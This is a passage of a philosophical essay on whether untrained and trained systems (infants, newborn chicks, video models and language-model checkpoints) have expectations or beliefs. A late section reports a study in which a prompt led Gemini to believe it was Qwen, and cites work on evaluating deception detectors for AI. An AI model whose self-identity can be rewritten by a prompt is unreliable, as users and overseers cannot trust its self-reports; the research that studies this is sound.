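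Critics of the infant studies suspect the same kind of mistake when they say infants may just prefer a longer swing or a familiar movement. The 1985 control experiment dealt with one such preference by moving the box aside. For a video model, the untrained copies are a more general control, like the random-weight baselines for probes. Psychologists have no equivalent control because they can't randomize the connections in an infant's brain and repeat the test.

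Even a trained model may succeed for the wrong reason. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, measured a V-JEPA model's surprise over the whole video and then only at the place and time of the impossible event. Early in training, the model got 66 of 150 video pairs right by the overall measure, which is no better than chance. In 19 of those 66, it was less surprised by the impossible event than by the matching part of the possible video, and only prediction errors elsewhere made the overall result correct. Trained models also score lower on IntPhys 2, a newer collection with moving cameras and more complicated scenes. High scores on the original IntPhys may therefore overstate what the models have learned.

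### Is an expectation a belief?

An expectation resembles a belief in that events can prove it wrong. Baillargeon and colleagues wrote that five-month-olds' behaviour is "guided by a belief in object permanence". But some expectations conflict with what a person believes. Someone who knows how a magician makes a coin vanish may still be surprised when it does. Two lines in a visual illusion may still look unequal after we have measured them and found them equal. If infants' expectations about hidden boxes work like this, they may be part of the visual system without being beliefs.

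One experiment that Margoni and colleagues describe suggests that infants' expectations are more flexible than illusions, which persist after we learn the explanation. Infants of five and a half months watched a toy rabbit pass behind a screen with a window in its upper half. They looked longer when a tall rabbit didn't appear in the window than when a short rabbit passed behind the same screen. Other infants, who first saw two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, looked equally long at both events, apparently because they worked out that two rabbits could produce the effect without either crossing the window. A critic could reply that seeing two rabbits also changed which events were familiar.

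Some infants also act on violated expectations. After a ball seems to roll through a solid wall, they tend to bang the ball, and after an object seems to float, they tend to drop it. They stop exploring the ball if they see that the wall has an archway. This behavior is much closer to the pattern of dispositions that Schwitzgebel requires for belief.

Five-month-olds match less of the pattern, because they look longer when the screen passes through the box but don't search for a hidden toy. Baillargeon and colleagues attribute the failure to search to immature coordination, but Bogartz and colleagues cite later research suggesting that this probably isn't the whole explanation. On Schwitzgebel's account, such an infant could be an in-between case who partly believes that the object is still there.

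In the invented example, the untrained video model's "surprise" score depends on whether a ball is in view at the end, and the score would be just as high if the ball had been there all along. No event violates an expectation, so a high score isn't evidence of one, and the model isn't even an in-between case. The word "predictor" is also misleading, because before training nothing has made the predictor's output resemble the encoder's numbers for later frames. The distance between them therefore isn't the error of a real prediction.

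### Davidson on surprise and language

Davidson, who argued that Swampman has no thoughts, also denied that creatures without language have beliefs. In his 1982 essay "Rational Animals", he connected belief with surprise. Suppose you believe you have a coin in your pocket, but you empty the pocket and find none. To be surprised, in Davidson's sense, you must realise that what you believed was false. That requires the concept of a belief, something that can be true or false regardless of what you think. Davidson held that we can get this concept only by communicating with others in language, which lets us compare our view of a shared world with theirs. He admitted he couldn't prove this, but he saw no other way to acquire the concept.

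If Davidson is right, an infant who can't yet speak or understand speech may be startled by the rotating screen but can't be surprised by it, and has no beliefs about the box. Many philosophers think this conclusion counts against his argument, because we explain so much of what infants and animals do by citing their beliefs.

Davidson's argument is weakest where it moves from being wrong to having the concept of being wrong. An infant who expects the box to stop the screen, and then sees the screen go through, can notice that the event differs from the one it expected. Both events involve only a screen and a box, so the infant doesn't need to think about beliefs. Davidson could answer that this is only a change of state, and that the earlier state counts as a belief only if the infant recognises it as mistaken. But that seems to demand too much. An adult who reaches for a cup, finds it empty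 and goes to refill it has corrected a false belief, usually without thinking about having had one.

Infants may also have some grasp of error before they can say much. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Wu, Merrick and Gweon (2024) showed infants aged 12 to 18 months a box of mostly red or mostly white balls. An experimenter appeared to draw a ball, looked at it privately, made a surprised or unsurprised face, and then revealed it. After an unsurprised face, infants looked longer at a ball of the rarer colour. After a surprised face, this difference disappeared or even reversed, as though they had expected the rarer colour. This suggests that they took the experimenter's surprise to mean that a prediction had failed, but they might have learned only that such a face goes with unusual things. Infants of this age also already understand some words, so the study doesn't directly refute Davidson's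 claim about language.

Davidson also argued that a dog barking up an oak tree can't believe that the cat went up that oak, because this would require many other beliefs about what trees are like. By the same reasoning, a five-month-old can't believe that a box is behind the screen, since it doesn't know what boxes are for or that people make them. This is a good reason to word our descriptions carefully, but a simpler one may be accurate. To explain the infant's looking, we need only say that it takes something solid, of about a certain height, to be behind the screen.

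No equally modest description fits the untrained video model, because its states don't track solid objects at all. Davidson's language requirement would rule out beliefs in the trained copies too, so it can't explain the difference that training makes. The ability to correct mistakes doesn't separate the two kinds of copy either, because the researchers keep the weights fixed during the test and a large error changes neither.

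During training, errors change the network's weights from the first batch of videos onward. An infant who learns from the impossible event changes an expectation it already had about solid objects, whereas the untrained network has no such expectation, and its first correction is only a small step towards acquiring one. The fact that the network learns from its first error therefore doesn't show that the error works like surprise.

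## Newly hatched chicks that expect hidden objects to persist

Infants who pass the rotating-screen test have months of experience, and newborns can't search for a hidden object. Chicks are much easier to test at the start of life. They can walk on the day they hatch, and as *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* explains, experimenters can control everything a chick sees from the onset of vision. Versace and Vallortigara (2015), in *Origins of Knowledge*, point out that nobody could ethically raise a baby this way.

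Chicks also have a strong motive to search for a hidden object. A newly hatched chick becomes attached to the first conspicuous object it sees, which in nature is usually its mother, and tries to stay near it. Biologists call this imprinting. Chicks will imprint on a red ball or an animated shape, so researchers can hide the object and record where the chick goes.

### Choosing a screen that could hide the object

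In *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks*, Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011) raised each chick alone with a small object. The chicks first practised rejoining the object after it moved behind one of two identical screens. In the test, the object disappeared and the chick then faced two screens that differed in slant, height or width. The chicks consistently went to the screen that could have been hiding the object rather than, for example, one too low to conceal it. The results were the same for chicks that had never been able to touch or peck the object.

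To pass this test, a chick has to take account of the object's size as well as remember where it went. But these chicks had already seen the object go behind screens and had rejoined it there, so the experiment can't show what a chick expects the first time something disappears.

### Chicks raised in virtual worlds

In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) removed that experience. They hatched eight chicks in darkness and kept each one alone in a chamber with computer monitors on two opposite walls. For four days, the only object each chick saw was a red, three-lobed shape that moved around a virtual room and never passed behind anything. The food was loose grain in transparent troughs, because a heap of grain doesn't behave like a solid object.

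The tests took place over the next six days. Each trial began when the chick walked up to the red object. Two virtual screens rose from the floor on either side of it, and the object moved behind one of them. In a harder version, one screen slid to the middle, covered the object and slid back with the object still behind it. The object stayed hidden for two minutes while a camera recorded which screen the chick stood near. Each chick completed 1,351 trials on average.

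In a second experiment, the researchers showed eight other chicks thousands of hiding events during their first four days. Four of the chicks always saw the screens drop to reveal the object where it had gone. The other four always saw it behind the opposite screen, which it couldn't have reached without visibly crossing the gap. The two rules were equally predictable. The chicks then completed an average of 1,661 test trials in which the screens never dropped.

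| What the chicks had seen | Test | Chicks that favoured the screen hiding the object, by normal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing ever hidden | Object moves behind a screen | 8 of 8 |
| Nothing ever hidden | Screen covers the object and carries it away | 7 of 8 |
| Hidden objects stay where they went | Object moves behind a screen | 4 of 4 |
| Hidden objects switch sides | Object moves behind a screen | 4 of 4 |

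These results are for the first minute after the object disappeared. The preference then faded. The chicks from the unnatural world behaved almost exactly like those from the natural one. Each group had only four chicks, but the many trials make each chick's measured preference reliable. If each chick had been equally likely to favour either screen, the chance of all eight favouring the screen they did would have been 1 in 256.

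Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching and is robust against opposing evidence, but the first claim goes too far. In *Using automated controlled rearing to explore the origins of object permanence*, Prasad, Wood and Wood (2019) found that the ability failed to develop in chicks raised with objects that visibly jumped from place to place. The chicks in the 2024 experiments had all seen an object move smoothly for four days before the tests. Chicks may not need to see anything hidden to develop object permanence, but they do seem to need to see objects move smoothly.

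### Simpler explanations

A chick could pass the easier test by going to the place where it last saw the object, without expecting anything to be there. This rule doesn't explain how chicks pass the harder test, because there they last saw the object in the middle of the room. An online post, *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence*, suggests a more flexible mechanism. A region of the brainstem might mark directions where there could be something worth approaching, and shift the mark along with any movement the chick sees. The mark would then follow the screen that slid over the object and away. The post presents this as a hunch, on which evolution fixed the procedure and the chick's experience doesn't alter it.

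The map could explain both of Wood and colleagues' experiments, but not why Chiandetti and Vallortigara's chicks chose screens of the right height or width. Those chicks had practised with screens, though, so neither study rules out both practice and a simple tracking mechanism.

The chicks from the unnatural world may also have been bad at learning its rule, regardless of whether they expected hidden objects to persist. In *Automated Study Challenges the Existence of a Foundational Statistical-Learning Ability*, Wood, Johnson and Wood (2019) spent a week showing 12 chicks of the same breed a stream of shapes in which, for example, a cross always followed a triangle. When the chicks then chose between this order and a new one, they spent 49.4% of their time near the familiar order, compared with 50% expected by chance. They did recognise the shapes, and spent 65.2% of their time near familiar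 shapes when the alternative was new ones. If chicks don't learn that a cross follows a triangle, they may not learn that an object that goes left comes back on the right. To show that object permanence blocked the learning, researchers would need to find that chicks can learn an equally arbitrary rule that doesn't violate object permanence.

The 2019 result is disputed. It contradicted an earlier study in which chicks preferred a new order after two hours with the old one. Santolin, Rosa-Salva and colleagues, who ran the earlier study, replied in *Statistical learning in domestic chicks is modulated by strain and sex* (2020) after testing 128 chicks of another strain. Females spent 64% of their time near the familiar order, while males showed no clear preference. Santolin and colleagues argue that opposite preferences can cancel out in a mixed group, and that long, repeated tests can hide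 a preference that appears in the first few minutes. They may be right, but chicks preferred the new order in the earlier study, and females preferred the familiar one in the 2020 study. If either preference counts as evidence of learning, a chance result is more likely to look like a success. The object-permanence tests avoid this problem because only one screen counts as correct.

Chicks in the unnatural world also had little reason to learn. The screens began to drop within 20 seconds after the object disappeared, so a chick at the wrong screen soon saw the object again anyway.

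Tests of chicks' surprise have given less clear results than tests of their searching. Szabó, Chiandetti and colleagues (2022) gave eight-day-old chicks a violation-of-expectation test in *Young domestic chicks spontaneously represent the absence of objects*. When a screen dropped to reveal an empty space, chicks looked for 15.4 seconds on average if an object should have been there and 12.7 seconds if they had seen it leave, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.078). Other chicks looked slightly less at an object that should have been absent than at one that should have been present. Chicks tend to inspect new things with the left eye, and they used it more when an object unexpectedly appeared than when one unexpectedly disappeared.

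### What "untrained" means for a chick

Even if a chick has never seen light, its brain has a much longer history than a random draw of weights. Natural selection can shape both what an animal does without experience and what it learns easily. Versace and Vallortigara describe an experiment in which researchers paired an unpleasant taste with either a colour or an odour over dozens of generations of fruit flies. Whether a cue had been reliable for a fly's ancestors affected how well the fly learned from it.

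A chick's visual system also receives a kind of training inside the egg. Before birds and mammals can see, waves of spontaneous activity spread across their retinas. Each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, much as a solid object does. To test what a network could learn from such waves, Pandey, Wood and Wood (*Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, 2026) trained small vision transformers on up to 160,000 simulated images of chick retinal waves. The training rewarded the networks for responding to images close together in time with similar internal states.

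Before training, the transformers grouped pictures of objects by colour, and their early layers didn't distinguish lines by angle. After training that included no pictures of objects, they grouped objects by shape, and their early layers responded similarly to lines at similar angles. The experiment didn't test object permanence, but it shows how a visual system can acquire useful structure before it sees anything. A newly hatched chick may therefore be more like a partly trained network than an untrained one.

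In their 1996 book *Rethinking Innateness*, Jeffrey Elman and colleagues distinguished three things that can be innate. Innate representations are specific patterns of connection strengths that exist before learning, like preset weights in a neural network. Innate architecture includes the types of nerve cell and the overall layout of their connections. Innate timing determines when parts of the brain develop and when they can learn. They thought that innate constraints on the human cortex came mostly from architecture and timing, and that innate representations there were rare.

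An untrained network has an architecture, and its engineers may have planned the timing of its training, but its random weights contain no innate representations in this sense. The symmetric sibling detector is symmetric because of its architecture, and some untrained image networks respond to edges for the same reason. Pandey and colleagues avoided convolutional networks because the design of those networks already includes oriented edge detectors and a hierarchy like that of a visual system.

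It is less clear which kind of innateness explains the chicks' behaviour. A fixed map in the brainstem would come closest to an innate representation. Wood and colleagues suggest that retinal waves, together with a learning rule that favours continuity over time, build the expectation before hatching. The expectation might then resist evidence because the evidence arrives after a critical period, when part of the brain has largely stopped changing.

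### Does a belief have to respond to evidence?

Normativists hold that a belief is defective if it is false. The chicks' expectation can be false. If the unnatural world had followed its rule during the tests, the object would have been behind the screen that the chicks avoided. We also have good reason to count this as the chicks' mistake, because natural selection presumably preserved the expectation for helping chicks find mothers who were out of sight. This would give the expectation a proper function, which random weights don't have.

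Some philosophers add that a believer must be able to give up a belief when the evidence goes against it. In *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, Helton (2020) argues that anyone who believes P and gets strong enough evidence against it is rationally obliged to revise the belief, and that people have this obligation only if they can meet it with the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have. Helton concludes that a state its owner can't revise in this way is something other than a belief, such as a supposition or a pretence. The revision needn't be voluntary, just as we recognise a friend's voice without deciding to.

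Flores (2023), in *Why think that belief is evidence-responsive?*, argues for a similar requirement from the purpose of the concept of belief. We use the concept to pick out attitudes that reasons can change, which matters when we deliberate with others or try to persuade them. On this view, believers need only the capacity to respond to evidence, even if they fail to use it. Flores therefore counts animal beliefs and some stubborn beliefs as genuine.

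The second chick experiment looks like a direct test of this capacity. The chicks saw thousands of events that contradicted object permanence and none that supported it, yet they behaved as if it were true. If they couldn't have behaved otherwise, then on Helton's view they didn't believe that hidden objects stay where they were hidden.

However, a chick might lack this general belief and still believe that its companion is behind the left screen. That particular belief seems easy to revise, since a chick that sees its companion on the right will presumably go there. The general principle might be a rule the chick uses to form such beliefs, just as the logic program used a rule that it didn't store as a sentence to infer "Ben is Ana's sibling." Four days of contrary experience didn't change the chick's rule in the experiment, but the chick may still be able to correct the conclusions it draws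 from that rule.

Helton's argument also depends on rational obligations, which chicks may not have. If they don't, its first step implies that they have no beliefs, even about where their food is. Flores's version avoids this result because it ties belief to a capacity.

Other philosophers deny or doubt that beliefs must respond to evidence. *The Revisability View of Belief*, by Helton, names Tim Bayne, Elisabeth Pacherie and Lisa Bortolotti among them. Delusions are central to this debate. A man convinced that an impostor has replaced his wife may say so sincerely, refuse to eat with her and ignore all proof of who she is. It is natural to say that he believes it. Helton accepts that a state may not be a belief even if someone endorses it, acts on it and reasons from it. Flores can say instead that the man has the capacity to respond to evidence but something masks it, as packing material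 masks the fragility of a glass.

The appeal to masking is plausible when a state changes under other conditions, but without such evidence the same appeal could be made for any state that never changes. For chicks, the results of Prasad and colleagues are suggestive, because visible jumps affected whether the expectation developed. But those chicks may never have had the expectation, in which case they didn't revise it.

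### Subdoxastic states and aliefs

Philosophers have also described states that guide thought or behaviour without being beliefs. In a 1978 paper, Stephen Stich called one group "subdoxastic", meaning that we aren't aware of them and that they are isolated from most of our inferences. For example, when you see how far away a cup is, your visual system uses small differences between the images in your two eyes. Some state in your head must register those differences, but you aren't aware of it and can't use it in other reasoning.

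We don't know what chicks are aware of, but there is some evidence about whether their expectation is isolated from other information. Chiandetti and Vallortigara's chicks combined it with the size and slant of the screens, so it isn't completely isolated. But chicks may not be able to use it for every purpose. Regolin, Vallortigara and Zanforlin (1995) describe an experiment by Ariane Etienne in which six-day-old chicks saw a mealworm disappear behind one of two screens. The chicks didn't reliably go to the correct screen at first, though some learned to. *Thinking chickens*, a review of research on chicken cognition, notes that chickens often do better on tasks that involve companions. If a chick can use the expectation to find a companion but not food, the expectation is closer to a subdoxastic state than to a belief.

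Tamar Gendler introduced another category, "alief", in 2008. Visitors who step onto the glass walkway high above the ground at the Grand Canyon believe it is safe, or they wouldn't step onto it, but many still tremble. Gendler says they have an alief, an automatic association between an apparent situation, a feeling and an urge to act. Aliefs can be innate and can occur in animals, and they don't respond to evidence as beliefs do.

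A chick that becomes distressed when its companion disappears and hurries to the spot would fit this description well. Alief could also explain why the unnatural world had so little effect. It explains the choice between a high screen and a low one less well, because the chick has to work out which screen could hide the object.

An untrained network has neither sort of state. Subdoxastic states typically supply information to a system that has beliefs, as when visual processing gives you the distance to a cup. The random layers of an untrained classifier pass numbers only to other random layers. The classifier that labels everything "dog" responds automatically, but it has no feelings or urges for the label to trigger.

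### Is the training procedure part of the believer?

Helton requires that revising a belief be something the subject does. A network can't do this alone, because a separate training program makes every change to its weights. A trained image classifier whose weights are frozen can't change them either, so the problem doesn't come from the weights being random.

We could instead count the network and its training program as one system. A chick's brain also needs a learning rule, such as one Wood and colleagues discuss, which changes the connection between two nerve cells according to the timing of their signals. Nobody treats this rule as separate from the chick. The training program runs outside the network, but it is hard to see why that alone should matter. Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar point in 1998 with the example of Otto, a man with memory loss who writes things down in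 a notebook. They argued that the notebook holds some of his beliefs because he always carries it and relies on it as others rely on memory.

A training program isn't always available in this way, since engineers decide when to run it and usually disconnect it before release. People also often supply the correct answers, whereas a chick has to get its evidence through its own senses. This difference is smaller for a video model, which learns by comparing its output with the rest of the video. So while training continues, there is a reasonable case for treating the network and the program as a single learner.

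But the combined system can revise a belief only if it already has one. The rain network's first correction doesn't revise an existing view about the weather. That single training step lowered its output from 0.67 to 0.35, which looks like a loss of confidence in rain. But if the programmer had labelled the output "dry", the correct answer would have been 1, and the same training rule would have raised the output to 0.80.

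An untrained network combined with its training program can change in response to evidence. Helton treats that ability as necessary but not sufficient for belief, so the combined system can have it before it has any beliefs. A correction could change something the system had got wrong only after many earlier corrections had tied its output to actual rain.

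## The same language model before and after training

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a language model's weights from different points in training, so researchers can follow how the model changes from the start. The checkpoint for step 0 is the untrained model. Later checkpoints have the same architecture and started from the same random weights, so any difference between them comes from training. If a finished model believes that Paris is in France and the untrained one doesn't, comparing checkpoints should help show what changed.

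### From word counts to facts

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) tested checkpoints of the Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, on two kinds of artificial text. A program drew each token of the first kind according to how common it is in Pythia's training data, and each token of the second according to how often it follows the token before it. The models' loss on both kinds fell to a low point between training steps 64 and 256, earlier for the first kind. Each step uses about two million tokens of text. The loss then rose until about step 1,000, probably because the models had begun to rely on longer patterns that the artificial text lacked. It later fell again, apparently because the models had become able to pick up a text's statistics while processing it.

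Here are some invented probabilities for the word after "Paris is in":

| What the prediction takes into account | "the" | "France" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (step 0) | 0.002% | 0.002% |
| How common each word is | 5% | 0.01% |
| The previous word, "in" | 25% | 0.1% |
| All three words | 5% | 40% |

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found this order in more than 1,400 checkpoints, including some from models that aren't transformers. They tried to predict the probability a model gave to a word from how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how close it is in meaning to the earlier words. When word frequency had the most influence, these three measures accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation. After that, frequency mattered less and the four preceding words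 mattered more. Even at the end of training, the three measures accounted for at least half of the variation in every model.

It is harder to say when a model begins to recall facts, because it may complete "Paris is in" with "France" from a memorised string of words and still fail to answer "Which country is Paris in?" *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 2 on an easier task, answering questions about facts stated in the prompt. After 17 billion tokens, the model chose the right answer from four options 24.9% of the time, no better than guessing. Pythia had learned which tokens tend to follow which after roughly 500 million tokens, so answering questions seems to take much longer to learn, though the comparison is loose because the two models differ.

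How well a model recalls facts from its training depends on its size and on how much it has read about the topic. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested finished models' recall of scholarly references and found that it follows an S-shaped curve as x increases, where

x = a + b · log(number of parameters) + c · log(amount of training text on the topic)

This accounted for about 60% of the variation across 16 models. Models at the bottom of the curve make up references that only look right. If a similar curve holds within one model's training, the model learns common facts, such as where Paris is, early and obscure ones late or never. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), which tracks individual facts through training, adds that it is difficult even to count how often a model encounters a fact, because sentences that don't state the fact may still contain enough information to work it out.

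### What survives from the random draw

Training transforms a model's predictions but leaves some trace of the seed. Li and colleagues, who found that untrained transformers favour certain tokens, looked for such traces in the last hidden layer because training acts less directly on it than on the predicted tokens. They started four 12-layer models from different seeds and trained them on the same roughly 10 billion tokens of text in the same order.

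To compare two models, the researchers gave both the same random inputs and selected the internal numbers that were highest on average in both. For each of these numbers, they checked whether the inputs that raised it in one model also tended to raise it in the other. They then compared this agreement with the agreement between two tables of random numbers. Each trained model matched its own initial state, with p-values between 6 × 10⁻⁴ and 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Comparisons with initial states from other random seeds gave p-values between 0.035 and 0.43, all above the researchers' threshold of 0.01. The method can therefore identify which seed a model came from.

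The correlations behind these results are weak. The four models also had a LLaMA-style design, which favours hardly any token before training. The experiment therefore shows that a pattern in the internal states survives training, but not whether a trained model still favours the same token as it did before.

A trace can last and identify a model without being a belief. A typewriter with a crooked "e" leaves the same mark on every page it types, and a detective can use that mark to identify the machine, but the typewriter has no beliefs. Beliefs also don't have to last or be distinctive. Someone can give up a belief in a moment, and hundreds of millions of people believe that Paris is in France.

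The traces also have the wrong kind of cause to be beliefs. Training on identical text makes models' predictions alike, but it didn't make the four models' traces alike. In one set of models that Michaelov and colleagues trained on the same text, the predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher from step 80 onwards, even across different seeds and designs. Whatever a model has learned about Paris is part of what the text makes models share, while the trace is left over from the random draw. Like the trace, the chicks' expectation resisted evidence, but it was about where a hidden object was, whereas the trace isn't about anything.

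### The causes and effects of a belief

For functionalists, what makes something a belief is what it does, in the same way that a hard drive can be made of steel or plastic and use magnetic tape or lasers. On this view, a network's material doesn't prevent it from having beliefs. Mandelbaum and Ballarini divide the role of a belief into what causes it, how it interacts with other mental states, and what actions it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several of the typical patterns:

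| Part of the role | Typical pattern |
|---|---|
| Cause: perception | Looking at a red shirt in good light causes the belief that it is red |
| Cause: inference | Thinking about Q, and about the fact that Q implies P, causes someone who believes both to believe P |
| Interaction | The believer treats P as true when reasoning about related matters |
| Effect: action | Wanting something, and believing that an action will bring it about, causes an intention to act |
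| Effect: speech | Believing P leads to saying P when the believer has reason to be sincere |

The untrained and trained models differ first in what could have caused a belief that Paris is in France. At step 0, no text about Paris has affected the weights. Putting the sentence "Paris is in France" in the prompt doesn't make up for this, because it changes the probabilities of "France" and "Spain" arbitrarily. Sentences about Paris and France did change the trained model's weights, much as most people learn where distant cities are by reading or hearing about them.

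A falsehood that appears often enough in the training text would also become probable, so one might object that a model responds to repetition instead of evidence. Michaelov and colleagues found that even well-trained models give common words somewhat more probability than the preceding words justify. But repetition may shape human beliefs in a similar way. According to what Mandelbaum and Ballarini call the Spinozan theory, people automatically believe any claim they come across, and rejecting it takes further effort. If that is right, people too normally form beliefs from what they read without first weighing the evidence.

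A state that plays the right internal role should also combine with other information. Someone who believes that Paris is in France and learns that France uses the euro will conclude that Paris uses the euro. Capable trained models draw such conclusions easily. Some evidence also suggests that they assemble an answer from separate parts. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) found that information about the relation in a question, such as being located in a country, begins to control the output earlier in the network than information about the entity, such as Paris, by 31% to 44% of the network's depth. At step 0, the model has no information about Paris or France to combine.

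The trained model also meets the condition on speech, because it generates the answer that Paris is in France for many different wordings of the question. The untrained model has no such tendency. If its random initial weights happen to make "France" slightly more probable than "Spain" after one wording, another wording may reverse the order.

Action is the hardest condition for the trained model to meet. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that we usually infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety. We are much less sure what, if anything, a language model wants. In an ordinary conversation, its only actions are its statements, so we can't check what it says against what it does. Models that book trips or edit files give us better evidence. If a user asks for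 a hotel in France and the model books one in Paris, its state about Paris has guided an action, although the goal came from the user.

The philosopher Brian Loar put most weight on perception and action, the two parts of belief's functional role that a text-only model fills least directly. The untrained model doesn't fill any part of that role, and a functionalist who agrees with Loar may doubt that the model has beliefs even after training.

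### Predicting choices from a single number

Smolin and Wilder got around the problem of unknown goals by stating a goal in each question. One of their three sets of cases described patients who might have chronic kidney disease. A model had to decide, for example, whether to screen a patient if the probability of disease had to be at least 20%. In another version, it could accept a bet that won 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. In a third, missing a case was four times as costly as screening a healthy patient. All three have the same cutoff, since

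cutoff = 1 / (r + 1)

where r is the size of the win or the relative cost of a missed case. If the model's degree of belief that a patient has the disease is 0.25, it should accept the bet when r is 4, because its expected gain is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 points. When r is 2, the expected result is a loss of 0.25 points, so it should refuse.

Each case came with 13 yes-or-no decisions, a request for a numerical probability and two multiple-choice questions about how likely the event was. The researchers inferred a number z between 0 and 1 for each case, and modelled each decision as

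log-odds of choosing "yes" = a + b · (log-odds of z)

with its own a and b for each question. They required b to be positive, so that a higher z always made "yes" more likely. They then inferred z from the three likelihood answers and predicted the decisions, or the other way round.

For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. Using two numbers per case instead of one made no detectable difference. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive power that all the other answers gave together. Weaker models' stated probabilities predicted their choices less well, and these models often needed a higher z to say yes when the question was about a bet. These results are good evidence that something in the strongest models links what they say to what they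 choose, as a degree of belief would. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all the results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

The researchers tested only trained models, so we can only infer what would happen at step 0. An untrained model would print gibberish, and the researchers kept only cases with usable answers to all 16 questions, so there would probably be nothing to analyze. We could instead compare the probabilities the model gives to the letters "A" and "B", which stood for the two options in each decision.

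The untrained model might then do better than chance. A patient's details would pass through the same random weights for every question and might slightly favour "A" each time. In the medical decisions, "A" always meant yes, so one number per patient could predict some of the choices without having anything to do with kidney disease. We could check for this by swapping the options. A model that tracks the disease would switch from "A" to "B" for the same patient, while an untrained model's slight preference would probably stay much the same. Smolin and Wilder's test would need this control if it were run on early checkpoints.

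### Changes of context and role

A trained model's answers can change a great deal with the prompt, which is a serious objection to saying that it has beliefs. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then described itself as Qwen, and the researchers found this hard to reverse without strong contrary evidence or tricks. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. When other prompts gave it a far-fetched role, such as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, it almost always called itself Gemini again once they told it to stop roleplaying. They conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, while the far-fetched prompts only got it to play a role.

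If a user asks for a story in which Paris is in Spain, a trained model will write one. This doesn't show that the model believes Paris is in Spain, since a novelist who knows where Paris is could write the same story. If the model goes back to saying that Paris is in France when the story is over, it makes sense to say that it believed this all along, whereas an untrained model has no answer to go back to.

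Some changes are harder to explain as pretence. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came first. Some of what looks like the model's belief may therefore belong to a particular conversation and not to the weights. People also change their minds as they think through a question, and some philosophers hold that human beliefs are stored in separate fragments that needn't agree. Still, someone whose views all changed in every conversation would hardly have views at all. This is a stronger objection to saying that a trained model has beliefs about a patient's chance of disease than about the location of Paris, because its answers about Paris are far more stable.

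### A point or a matter of degree?

If a trained model believes that Paris is in France and the untrained one doesn't, the belief must begin during training, but probably not at an exact step, because the different parts of a belief's role can develop at different times. In OLMo 2, after 17 billion tokens, a pattern that marked facts by their order in the prompt already explained 29% of the variance in the internal states under study, although the model's answers were still no better than guesses. Some abilities may appear suddenly, but a belief depends on several, so a sudden gain in one wouldn't establish when the belief began.

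When a model starts to have beliefs also depends on the proposition. A checkpoint might be reliable about Paris, less reliable about Ouagadougou and wrong about most villages. As with a child learning geography, there may be no single point at which the model starts to have beliefs.

Smith and colleagues say a system has a belief *to the extent that* we can predict its behaviour by assuming it does, which allows for partial belief. Schwitzgebel's account also allows for partial belief, and on his account training might never produce a clear case of belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (*AI Wellbeing*, 2025) note that a system without conscious experience could be at most a borderline believer on Schwitzgebel's account, because some of the dispositions he requires are dispositions to have feelings.

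Even if belief comes in degrees, the untrained model need not have any, because a gradual process can start from nothing. A man's beard grows gradually, and there is no exact moment when he first has one, but he has no beard just after shaving. At step 0, the model's answers about Paris have no connection with Paris except by luck, so there is nothing yet for training to strengthen.

The answer matters to people who think that a being's welfare depends on its beliefs and desires. On one popular theory, a life goes well to the extent that its owner gets what they want. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents may already have welfare in this sense. These programs use a language model to make plans, and they keep written records of their goals and observations. One such agent, in a simulated town, had the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party, so it invited the other residents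 and asked what they would like to do there. With an untrained model in the same program, the records would still contain the goal, but the agent would produce gibberish and invite nobody. The theory therefore gives no reason to think that deleting an untrained model harms it. Partly trained models are less clear. If desires also develop by degrees, it may be indeterminate whether anything can go well or badly for a model at some checkpoints.
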